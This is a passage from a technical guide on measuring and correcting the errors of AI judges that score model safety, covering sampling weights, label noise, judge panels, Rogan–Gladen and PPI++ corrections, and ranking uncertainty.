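Each harmful response in the flagged sample represents two harmful responses in the full set, and each one in the passed sample represents twenty. The 100 flagged and 5 passed harmful responses therefore represent 200 and 100, which gives the judge an estimated sensitivity of 200 out of 300, or 67%. Without the weights, its sensitivity would appear to be 100 out of 105, or 95%.

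Reweighting removes this bias but leaves much of the uncertainty. The estimate of 100 missed responses is based on finding only five, so sampling error alone means the true number could plausibly be from about 30 to 230. The judge's sensitivity could therefore be between 46% and 86%.

To narrow that range, evaluators can sample more of the passed responses that a second judge flags or that don't look like refusals. Every response must still have a known, nonzero chance of selection. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only responses that another judge had flagged, so no weighting could account for harmful responses outside that group.

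Evaluators can also use stronger attacks to collect more harmful responses. These responses may be easier or harder to judge than those in the original evaluation, so the judge's error rates may differ. Evaluators can reuse a well-designed set of labels to adjust the models' scores.

### When people disagree about the labels

Random mistakes in human labels make every judge look worse, but they don't change which judge is best. If annotators mislabel a share e of responses at random, a judge with true accuracy a agrees with them at a rate of e + (1 − 2e)a. At e = 0.3, judges with accuracies of 90% and 80% agree with the labels on 66% and 62% of responses. The gap between them shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4, so evaluators would need many more labels to be sure which judge is better.

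Errors in human labels can make a less accurate judge look better if it shares those errors. Suppose annotators label 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses but lack the expertise to recognise 30 of the harmful ones. A judge that misses the same 30 agrees with every label, although its true accuracy is 85%. A second judge catches all the harmful responses and wrongly flags 10 harmless ones, so it is right 95% of the time but agrees with only 80% of the labels. An evaluator who trusted the labels would choose the first judge, and its ranking would favour models that give the kind of harmful technical answers it misses. Subject experts should therefore label the technical cases.

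Unclear cases can also make the worse judge look better, even if the annotators make no mistakes. Say 40 of 100 responses could reasonably go either way, and the annotators call them all harmless. A judge that does the same, but gets 10 of the 60 clear cases wrong, agrees with the annotators 90% of the time. A judge that gets every clear case right but calls 30 of the unclear ones harmful agrees only 70% of the time. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, making annotators pick one label for unclear cases usually distorted the selection of a judge more than annotator error did, even at a 30% error rate.

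The early version of their paper also compares five judges on online comments. Raters had chosen between "very toxic", "toxic" and a combined option, "not toxic or hard to say". Nobody had asked the raters who chose the combined option whether they would also have accepted "toxic", so Guerdan and colleagues tried different assumptions about how many would have. If none would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions matched the human ones for 61% of comments and Mistral Small's for 6%. If 40% would have, the figures were 42% and 100%. Mistral Small probably called almost every comment toxic, which is correct only if nearly all of them count as toxic. Which judge was best therefore depended on the assumed percentage.

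In the simulations, collecting three ratings per response instead of one improved judge selection more than any other factor the researchers varied. If evaluators can't afford three ratings for every response, they can have a second person check the disagreements between the judge and the first annotator, plus a random sample of the agreements. The random sample can reveal mistakes that the judge and the annotator both made, which the FAR.AI team could not find by reviewing only disagreements.

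### Tests that need no human labels

Some weaknesses are cheap to find before annotators start work:

| Test | What a sound judge should do | What a failure can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two responses | Choose the same response | Position bias or random variation |
| Repeat the comparison | Give the same verdict | Random variation |
| Compare a response with itself | Declare a tie | Position bias, or a habit of always naming a winner |
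| Reword a response or change its layout | Keep its verdict | Sensitivity to style |
| Compare three models in pairs | Avoid a circle of preferences | Verdicts that no single ranking can explain |
| Edit a response to change the right label | Change its verdict | Failure to notice harm |

Swapping the order of the two responses can expose severe problems in current judges. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in chatbot responses, ran eight judges on every comparison in both orders. On average, 31.4% of verdicts were inconsistent after the swap, and the best judge's rate was 24.4%. Some of this may be random variation, so evaluators should also repeat the comparisons in the original order. If 10% of verdicts change on a repeat and 30% change after a swap, position probably accounts for most of the difference.

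*The Coin Flip Judge?* has the most detailed test of repeated runs. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, each compared the same pairs of answers to 29 general tasks, repeating every comparison 50 times. The flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that differ from the judge's most common verdict on a task, averaged 13.6% and varied widely. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but eight tasks per judge had rates above 20%, and the highest was 56%. Both answers to each task were good, so the judges probably flipped more often than they would when comparing a refusal with detailed harmful instructions.

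The order of the two answers also varied randomly between the 50 runs, so the 13.6% includes position effects. Setting the temperature to zero cut the flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini but only to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Paraphrasing the judge's instructions changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, so evaluators should test the exact wording they plan to use.

Even when many verdicts change between runs, the changes can largely cancel out in the overall score, as they did in Ayyagari's tests. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran Arena-Hard comparisons between two closely matched models. The outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts, but the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. Switching to a different judge moved it by up to four points, so repeated runs with the same judge missed the larger source of uncertainty in that comparison.

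The Judge Reliability Harness, Dev and colleagues' open-source tool, automates several of these tests. A language model rewrites responses from a benchmark, a second model checks the rewrites, and the tool runs the judge on them and reports how often its verdicts match the expected ones. Unlike the consistency tests, the tool's "label flip" test rewrites a response so that the correct verdict changes. This catches a judge that always answers "safe", which would pass every consistency test. On average, the four judges gave the expected verdict on 63% of these rewritten responses from HarmBench and 50% of those from FORTRESS, although the samples were very small.

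Even automated tests of a judge can require people to check the test material. When the harness edited agent records to introduce violations, human reviewers had to change 14 of the 16, mainly because the model doing the editing had safety restrictions. If an edit fails to introduce a violation and nobody notices, the harness counts the judge's correct verdict as an error.

Consistency tests can't detect a stable bias. OpenAI Moderation, for example, wrongly flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. A judge with this bias could make the same error on every run, in either response order and after most rewording, and still look highly reliable. Adding features such as apologies to responses can expose a stable bias, but only one the evaluator already suspects. Human labels on real responses can reveal biases the evaluator doesn't suspect.

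### What a panel of judges adds

A panel of judges can cancel errors that its members don't share. According to Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Verga and colleagues found in 2024 that panels of smaller, diverse models outperformed single large judges on six datasets. Kohli points out that they compared the panels with the average judge, which is easier to beat than the best one.

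Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families. In most of the tests, the judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, and 100 people had labelled each item. To measure how much independent information a panel provides, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, r is 0 and nine judges count as nine votes. On the main dataset r was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/r, or about 2.6.

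The nine-judge panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had made independent errors, the panel should have been right on about 94%. On a second dataset, the best single judge was right on 84.2% of items and the panel on 77.7%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

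Choosing judges from different companies didn't make their errors independent. The three pairs with the most strongly correlated errors were all made up of judges from different companies, and a panel with one judge from each family was worth only 1.93 independent votes. The more complex voting methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges.

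Kohli's data may exaggerate the correlation between judges' errors, because people disagreed moderately or strongly on two-thirds of the items. If the majority label on such an item is questionable, all nine judges can appear to make the same mistake. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli's tests didn't cover safety, though the safety judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also tended to make the same mistakes.

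A panel can be useful even with few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, used 21 combinations of judge model and prompt. Together they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed each individual judge. Errors correlated more strongly within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34), so a new family added more than a new prompt did. Without human labels, an evaluator can't tell which judge is best, so a panel may be safer than picking one.

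The main danger is treating every vote as separate evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, with an average error correlation of 0.206. Treating their votes as independent understated the variance of the average vote by a factor of about 2.85, so intervals should have been about 1.7 times as wide. When ten judges assess 100 pairs, evaluators should treat their votes as 100 observations rather than 1,000. Counting each vote as a new comparison in a Bradley–Terry fit would likewise make the ranking look more certain than it is.

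Another approach gives more weight to the more reliable judges. *Who can we trust?* (2026) introduces BT-sigma, a version of the Bradley–Terry model that estimates each judge's reliability from the comparisons themselves, without human labels. If competitors i and j have strengths s_i and s_j, the model predicts that judge k will prefer i with probability

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j) / σ_k)).

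The larger a judge's σ_k, the closer its preferences are to 50% for a given difference in strength between two models. For a strength difference of 2, the predicted preference is 88% if σ_k is 1 and 62% if it is 4. The fit estimates the strengths and the σ_k values together, and judges with a small σ_k have more influence on the ranking.

BT-sigma improved rankings slightly when eight small open models judged summaries of news articles. The average Spearman correlation with human rankings was 0.505, compared with 0.494 for a fit that treated all judges as equally reliable and 0.452 for a simple average of their preferences. The gains were mixed on chatbot dialogues. The method needs the probabilities that a judge assigns to its possible answers, and many commercial models don't provide them.

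BT-sigma mostly measures whether a judge is consistent. Its reliability estimates correlated at 0.90 with how well judges avoided circular preferences, but only at 0.72 with how well their rankings matched human ones. A judge that consistently favours long answers can therefore receive a large weight. If most of the panel shares that preference, the combined ranking may also favour long answers, because without human labels BT-sigma can't distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

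## Correcting rankings with human labels

Evaluators can use human labels to measure a judge's mistakes and then correct the scores in a ranking. If they know how often the judge misses harmful responses and how often it flags harmless ones, they can estimate the share of a model's responses that is harmful from the share the judge flags. This only works if the error rates are right for each model, and if they aren't, the correction can make a wrong ranking look more convincing.

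### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The correction starts from the formula for the share of responses that a judge flags when a share h is harmful:

observed rate = h × sensitivity + (1 − h) × false positive rate.

Sensitivity minus the false positive rate is Youden's J, so the observed rate equals the false positive rate plus J × h. Solving for h gives

h = (observed rate − false positive rate) / J.

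Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, where an imperfect test also gives some healthy people positive results. Subtracting the false positive rate removes the flags that the judge would produce if every response were harmless. Dividing by J scales up what remains, because each extra percentage point of harmful responses raises the flagged share by only J points.

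The correction can repair a wrong order between two models, but only with each model's own error rates:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 10% | 14% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Judge's false positive rate | 2% | 2% |
| Flagged | 10.8% | 10.1% |
| Corrected with the model's own error rates | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 10.0% | 9.2% |

The judge flags fewer responses from B than from A because it misses 40% of B's harmful ones, so B looks safer. Correcting B's result with B's own error rates gives its true rate of harmful responses, 14%. Correcting it with A's error rates instead increases B's apparent advantage from 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points.

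A shared correction cannot change the order of two models, because it subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same J. The correction is useful only when the judge's error rates are the same for every model. In that case, the raw order is already right, apart from chance, and the correction restores the size of the gaps between scores.

Correcting with the wrong false positive rate distorts the estimate most when harm is rare. Suppose a third model's responses are harmful 2% of the time, and the judge has the same sensitivity as for A but a false positive rate of 5%. Correcting with A's error rates would then give an estimated harmful share of about 5.3%.

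### How precise the corrected rates are

A corrected rate is less certain than the raw one, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an approximate variance that includes both sources of uncertainty:

variance = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − h)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + h² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / J².

Here r is the share of n responses that the judge flags, f is the judge's false positive rate on m₀ responses labelled harmless, and s is its sensitivity on m₁ responses labelled harmful.

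Suppose the judge labels 10,000 responses from each model in the table, and people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses from each. The corrected rates are then 10% for A, give or take 3 percentage points, and 14% for B, give or take 4.8. The difference is 4 points with a margin of error of 5.6, so the evaluator can't rule out a tie. With 1,000 harmless labels per model, the margin falls to about 3.1 points, so the evaluator can conclude that B is less safe.

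Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, perhaps ten responses of each kind, and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels. In this example, the best division is roughly four harmless responses per harmful one for model A, and two for model B.

They also tested the correction on win rates for six older models on Chatbot Arena, which measures general quality. GPT-4.1 mini was the judge, and 10% of the human votes served as the calibration set. Over 100 random splits, the correction brought the average error closer to zero for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95 to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

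### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them. A later version, *PPI++* (2023), adds a weight λ that controls how much influence the judge has:

estimate = human average on the labelled responses + λ × (judge average on the unlabelled responses − judge average on the labelled responses).

For example, people might label 200 randomly chosen responses from model B and find that 30, or 15%, are harmful. The judge flags 12% of those 200 responses but only 10.1% of the 9,800 unlabelled ones. The labelled sample therefore probably contains a slightly higher share of harmful responses than the unlabelled ones, so 15% is probably slightly too high. Weighting the difference between the judge's two rates by 0.75 gives an estimate of 15 + 0.75 × (10.1 − 12), or about 13.6%.

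The judge's mistakes don't bias this estimate, because the same mistakes affect both judge averages and cancel in the difference. This holds for any fixed weight. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original PPI. With n unlabelled and m labelled responses, the weight with the smallest variance is

λ = n/(n + m) × h(1 − h)J / (r(1 − r)),

which is about 0.75 for model B. As J approaches zero, so does the weight, and the estimate falls back on the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction instead divides by J, so a poor judge makes it wildly unstable.

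*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with large samples, plain PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ with the best weight has an even lower variance, and for yes-or-no labels no standard estimator can improve on it. In the paper's simulations of a judge with 60% sensitivity and specificity, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

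They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena battles between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. With 10% of the battles labelled (41 to 49 human votes), the 90% intervals for a win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 with PPI++. The judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, were weak here, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The human votes alone would give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide, so PPI++ protected the estimate from bad judges but seems not to have reduced the number of human labels needed.

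### What each method assumes

PPI++ needs human labels for a random sample of each model's responses in the evaluation. Rogan–Gladen can use a calibration set with a different share of harmful responses, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on that set as in the evaluation.

This matters if an evaluator uses a stronger attack to collect enough harmful responses for calibration. Suppose 40% of model B's responses to that attack are harmful, compared with 14% in the real evaluation. If the judge's error rates are the same in both, plain PPI would estimate the harmful share in the real evaluation at about 25%, while Rogan–Gladen would still give 14%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the share of correct answers in simulated calibration sets. But if the stronger attack changes the judge's error rates, Rogan–Gladen is biased too.

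Applying PPI++ with another model's labels doesn't avoid the problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the weight would have to be 1/J to remove the bias, which turns the estimate into the Rogan–Gladen correction. The method would then have the same instability and depend on the same assumption that the judge treats both models alike.

A third approach estimates the harmful share and the judge's error rates together. Chen and colleagues show that a maximum-likelihood fit of this kind is as precise as the best PPI++ estimate in large samples. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a constrained version that can use different error rates for different kinds of output. That would suit a judge that classifies plain refusals accurately but often wrongly flags refusals that explain the danger.

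### How many human labels a judge can save

Human labels can estimate a model's harmful share without any judge, so a correction is worthwhile only if it gives a more precise answer from the same labels. The variance formulas from Chen and colleagues allow a direct comparison. The table below assumes randomly chosen human labels and unlimited judge verdicts, and sets the variance of the human labels alone to 1:

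| Model | Harmful | Sensitivity | False positive rate | PPI++ | Plain PPI | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 2% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| B | 14% | 60% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| C | 2% | 90% | 5% | 0.77 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

To match the precision of human labels alone, PPI++ needs 28% as many human labels for model A and 77% as many for model C, which rarely gives harmful responses. For model C, the other two corrections are less precise than ignoring the judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) shows that plain PPI is less precise than human labels alone whenever the variance of the judge's labels is more than twice their covariance with the human labels. In large samples, PPI++ is never less precise than human labels alone, because it can reduce the judge's weight.

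Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85%, and 85% is enough only when half of the responses are harmful. At 90%, the harmful share must be between 17% and 83%. For a model that gives harmful responses 2% of the time, both would need to be about 98%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on one set of Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

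Dorner and colleagues proved that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In a safety evaluation, this applies when the judge mislabels responses at least as often as the model gives harmful ones.

The limit is easy to check for PPI++, because the share of labels it saves equals the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Suppose a share h of a model's responses is harmful, with h below one half, and the judge is wrong on the same share. The best it can do is catch every harmful response and wrongly flag an equal number of harmless ones. The squared correlation is then

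(1 − 2h) / (2(1 − h)),

which is always below one half. For a model that is harmful 2% of the time, the largest possible saving is 49%. The judge of model C is wrong on 5.1% of responses and saves only 23%.

This makes correction least useful for the safest models, which are often the ones an evaluator most wants to rank. A judge can still help people find harmful responses to label, but it can replace only a limited share of the human labels.

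### When a shared correction gives the wrong order

Labelling every model's responses is expensive, so evaluators may want to estimate a judge's error rates once and use them for all models. Fiedler tested this on comparisons of accuracy, not safety, so the positive class is a correct answer. J has the same value whichever class counts as positive.

The simulations compared two models with a true accuracy gap of 5 percentage points. The judge was poor on the first model, with a J of 0.3, and Fiedler gradually raised its J on the second. The shared Rogan–Gladen correction became more biased as the difference in J grew. When J reached 0.6 on the second model, the shared correction was further from the true gap than the raw verdicts were, and its 95% intervals contained that gap less often. PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed fairly accurate throughout.

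In a hypothetical example, two models are right 60% and 65% of the time, and a judge whose sensitivity equals its specificity on each model passes 53% of the first model's answers and 59% of the second's. The raw gap of 6 points happens to be close to the true gap of 5, but dividing it by the first model's J of 0.3 increases it to 20.

Fiedler then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judge, Mistral Large, received a model's reasoning without its final answer and classified whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key supplied the true labels. A third of the 717 questions formed the calibration set.

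Gemma was more accurate than Qwen (76.6% against 71.8%), but the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. It accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma's. J was 0.09 for Gemma (95% interval −0.06 to 0.25) and 0.38 for Qwen (0.28 to 0.49).

| Estimate | Gemma's lead over Qwen, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
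| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, same number of labels as the shared correction | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

The shared correction put Qwen 33 points ahead, with an interval entirely on the wrong side of zero. As expected, the correction roughly divided the raw gap by Qwen's J. Correcting with separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Results were similar with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, for which the shared correction gave a gap of −21.8 points, with an interval from −34.1 to −11.7.

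PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overestimated Gemma's lead by roughly 10 points, and neither of its intervals contained the true value. The cause was probably an unlucky calibration sample, since PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled answers when the judge is this weak. Its estimates from the second judge, which used the same calibration questions, were also about 9 points too high.

A shared correction can distort a comparison between two models even when the judge's error rates for them look similar. On the maths questions, Mistral Large's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. Gemma was only 0.3 points more accurate than Qwen, but the shared correction put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 15.6. PPI++ put Qwen ahead by 0.9 points, with an interval that included zero.

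Raw scores can also look more accurate than they are. On the law questions, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's, although only 33% and 31% were correct. The gap between the two models was still almost exactly right because the judge happened to overrate both by about the same amount.

### Checking a shared correction with fewer labels

An evaluator can use one calibration set for all models and still test whether it works for each. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) use one model's outputs to learn how a judge's scores translate into reference labels. They then label a small sample of outputs from every other model and check whether the average difference between the translated scores and the labels is zero. If it isn't, they recalibrate for that model or decline to report a score for it.

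The study tested this on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts with five versions of a chatbot. The calibration worked for three versions but failed for one designed to be unhelpful, whose translated scores were far too high. With reference labels for 5% of the responses, the method ordered 99% of pairs correctly. However, the reference labels came from GPT-5, so the study shows that a cheap judge can reproduce a more expensive judge's ranking, but not that it can reproduce people's.

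The test also needs enough labels to detect errors large enough to change the ranking. If two models differ by 2 percentage points, a test that can only detect errors above 5 points could pass both and still leave them in the wrong order.

*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) uses earlier models to correct the judge's win rate for a new one. For each earlier model, it measures the gap between the win rate from human votes and the win rate from the judge. The range of those gaps shows how wrong the judge might be about the new model, and gives a provisional interval before people have voted on it. The same method works for Bradley–Terry strengths. It assumes that the judge's errors on the new model resemble its errors on the earlier ones. That could fail in a safety evaluation if, for example, the new model is the first to explain its refusals at length.

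### Corrections in a pairwise ranking

The same corrections apply to a win rate. Suppose the judge picks A's response in 90% of the comparisons where people prefer A's, and in 30% of those where they prefer B's. If people prefer each model half the time, the judge gives A a 60% win rate. Subtracting 30% from that win rate and dividing by 0.6, the difference between the judge's two rates, recovers the true 50%.

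Correcting every pair separately takes a lot of human labels. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, so 200 human comparisons per pair would mean 38,000 comparisons. The alternatives are to correct the judge's probabilities or the whole Bradley–Terry fit.

If the judge reports a probability for each verdict, human labels can show whether it is overconfident. *Who can we trust?* tested a method that divides the log-odds of a judge's preferences by a constant, called a temperature, chosen to best match human judgments, and then fits the Bradley–Terry model to the adjusted probabilities. If a judge reports 90% for verdicts that people agree with only 70% of the time, a temperature of about 2.6 turns 90% into 70%. This can narrow gaps between models' scores that are too wide, but it can't undo a systematic preference for one model, because any response the judge prefers stays above 50%.

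A prediction-powered fit can. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) applies the idea behind PPI++ to the quantity that the Bradley–Terry fit minimises, which measures how badly a set of strengths predicts the verdicts:

total loss = loss on human verdicts + λ × (loss on the judge's unlabelled verdicts − loss on the judge's labelled verdicts).

Each loss is an average over comparisons, and a comparison is "labelled" if people also judged it. If people prefer a model less often than the judge does in the labelled comparisons, the fit lowers that model's strength. The judge's verdicts on the unlabelled comparisons mainly reduce noise.

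In the two-model case, suppose the judge gives A a 65% win rate over many comparisons. People prefer A in 55% of a random sample of them, while the judge prefers A in 66% of the same sample. With a weight of 0.5, A's corrected win rate is 55 + 0.5 × (65 − 66), or 54.5%. The correction reduces A's lead from 108 Elo points to 31.

Each human comparison provides information about two models, and the fit combines this information across pairs. People therefore don't have to compare every pair, but every model needs enough human comparisons, including those models that the judge ranks last. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) also builds a ranking from both human comparisons and those of a strong language model.

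### Correcting for order, length and family

Some biases can be built into the Bradley–Terry model without human labels. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, model the log-odds that a judge picks the first response as

sensitivity × (strength of first − strength of second) + position effect + length effect + family effect.

Here "sensitivity" means how strongly a judge reacts to a difference in quality, not the share of harmful responses it flags. Each judge has its own sensitivity and its own three effects. The length effect depends on how much longer one response is, and the family effect applies when only one response comes from a model in the judge's family.

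Averaging over both orders removes the advantage of the first position, but position bias still makes the averaged verdicts less sensitive to small quality differences. If D is the share of equally good pairs in which a judge picks the first response minus the share in which it picks the second, small differences shrink to 1 − D² times their true size on the log-odds scale. A judge that picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so small differences shrink to 36% of their true size. A method that gives more weight to sensitive judges would then discount this judge too heavily.

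Liu and colleagues reanalysed 65,208 verdicts from four datasets on general quality. Adding the position effect lowered the prediction loss on held-out verdicts by 14 to 23%. On MT-Bench, the fit without it ranked claude-v1 first and GPT-4 second. Including it swapped the two, and the order of all six models then matched a ranking from 1,689 human votes. This is encouraging, but it is only one swap in a ranking of six models.

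OSCAR did much better in simulations with eight models and five judges. With 10,000 verdicts, it identified the best model in 96 of 100 runs, compared with 12 for a fit that adjusted only for length. The simulated judges had exactly the kinds of bias that OSCAR accounts for, so these results are close to a best case.

A judge may also favour something that the bias model leaves out, such as apologies. And the model might treat a real difference as bias. A longer harmful response may contain more usable instructions, so adjusting a safety ranking for length could hide part of the harm.

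Family effects can be impossible to separate from quality. Suppose two model families each supply one judge and one competitor, and both judges rate the competitors as equal. The competitors may be equal and the judges fair. Or one competitor may be better, but its own family's judge undervalues it and the other judge overvalues its own family's competitor by the same amount. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a competitor that should win 73% of comparisons gets exactly the same verdicts as one that should win 50%. More verdicts from these judges can't distinguish these cases, but human labels could, as could a judge from a third family if it has no bias between the two competitors.

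### When to report a tie or no ranking

The evaluator should report a tie when the interval for the corrected difference between two models includes zero, or when the difference is too small to matter in practice. The interval has to account for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, and it should be based on both models' responses to the same prompts, because some prompts are harder for every model.

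A longer ranking needs more caution because it involves more comparisons. If 20 models were equally safe and the evaluator checked every pair with a 95% interval, about 9 or 10 pairs would appear to differ. The evaluator should use wider intervals to allow for the number of pairs. Grouping models that the data can't separate is also more accurate than giving each of the 20 its own rank.

No correction can fix a ranking if the judge's labels contain almost no information about one of the models. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and the difference in J between models, all with intervals. If that difference is clearly not zero, the same correction can't be used for both models. If J may be close to zero for either model, the evaluator should rely on the human labels alone, and publish no ranking if there are too few of them.

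A break-even calculation shows how much a ranking depends on an uncertain error rate. In the example at the start of this section, the judge flags 10.8% of A's responses and 10.1% of B's. If its false positive rate is 2% for both and its sensitivity for A is 90%, A is less safe only if the judge's sensitivity for B is above about 83%. If an evaluator's interval for that sensitivity runs from 75% to 95%, the evaluator can't say which model is safer.

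Human labels may not be enough to correct the rankings of the safest models, because the labelled sample may contain no harmful responses. This happened with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on FAR.AI's leaderboard, so the judge's sensitivity and J are unknown for both. Rogan–Gladen can't be applied without those values, and PPI++ can't produce a useful interval when all the human labels are the same. The evaluator can instead report a tie, with an upper limit on each model's harmful share based on the number of randomly chosen responses that people checked. If people check 300 responses from each model and find none harmful, that limit is about 1%. Ranking the models would then require many more labels or a harder test.
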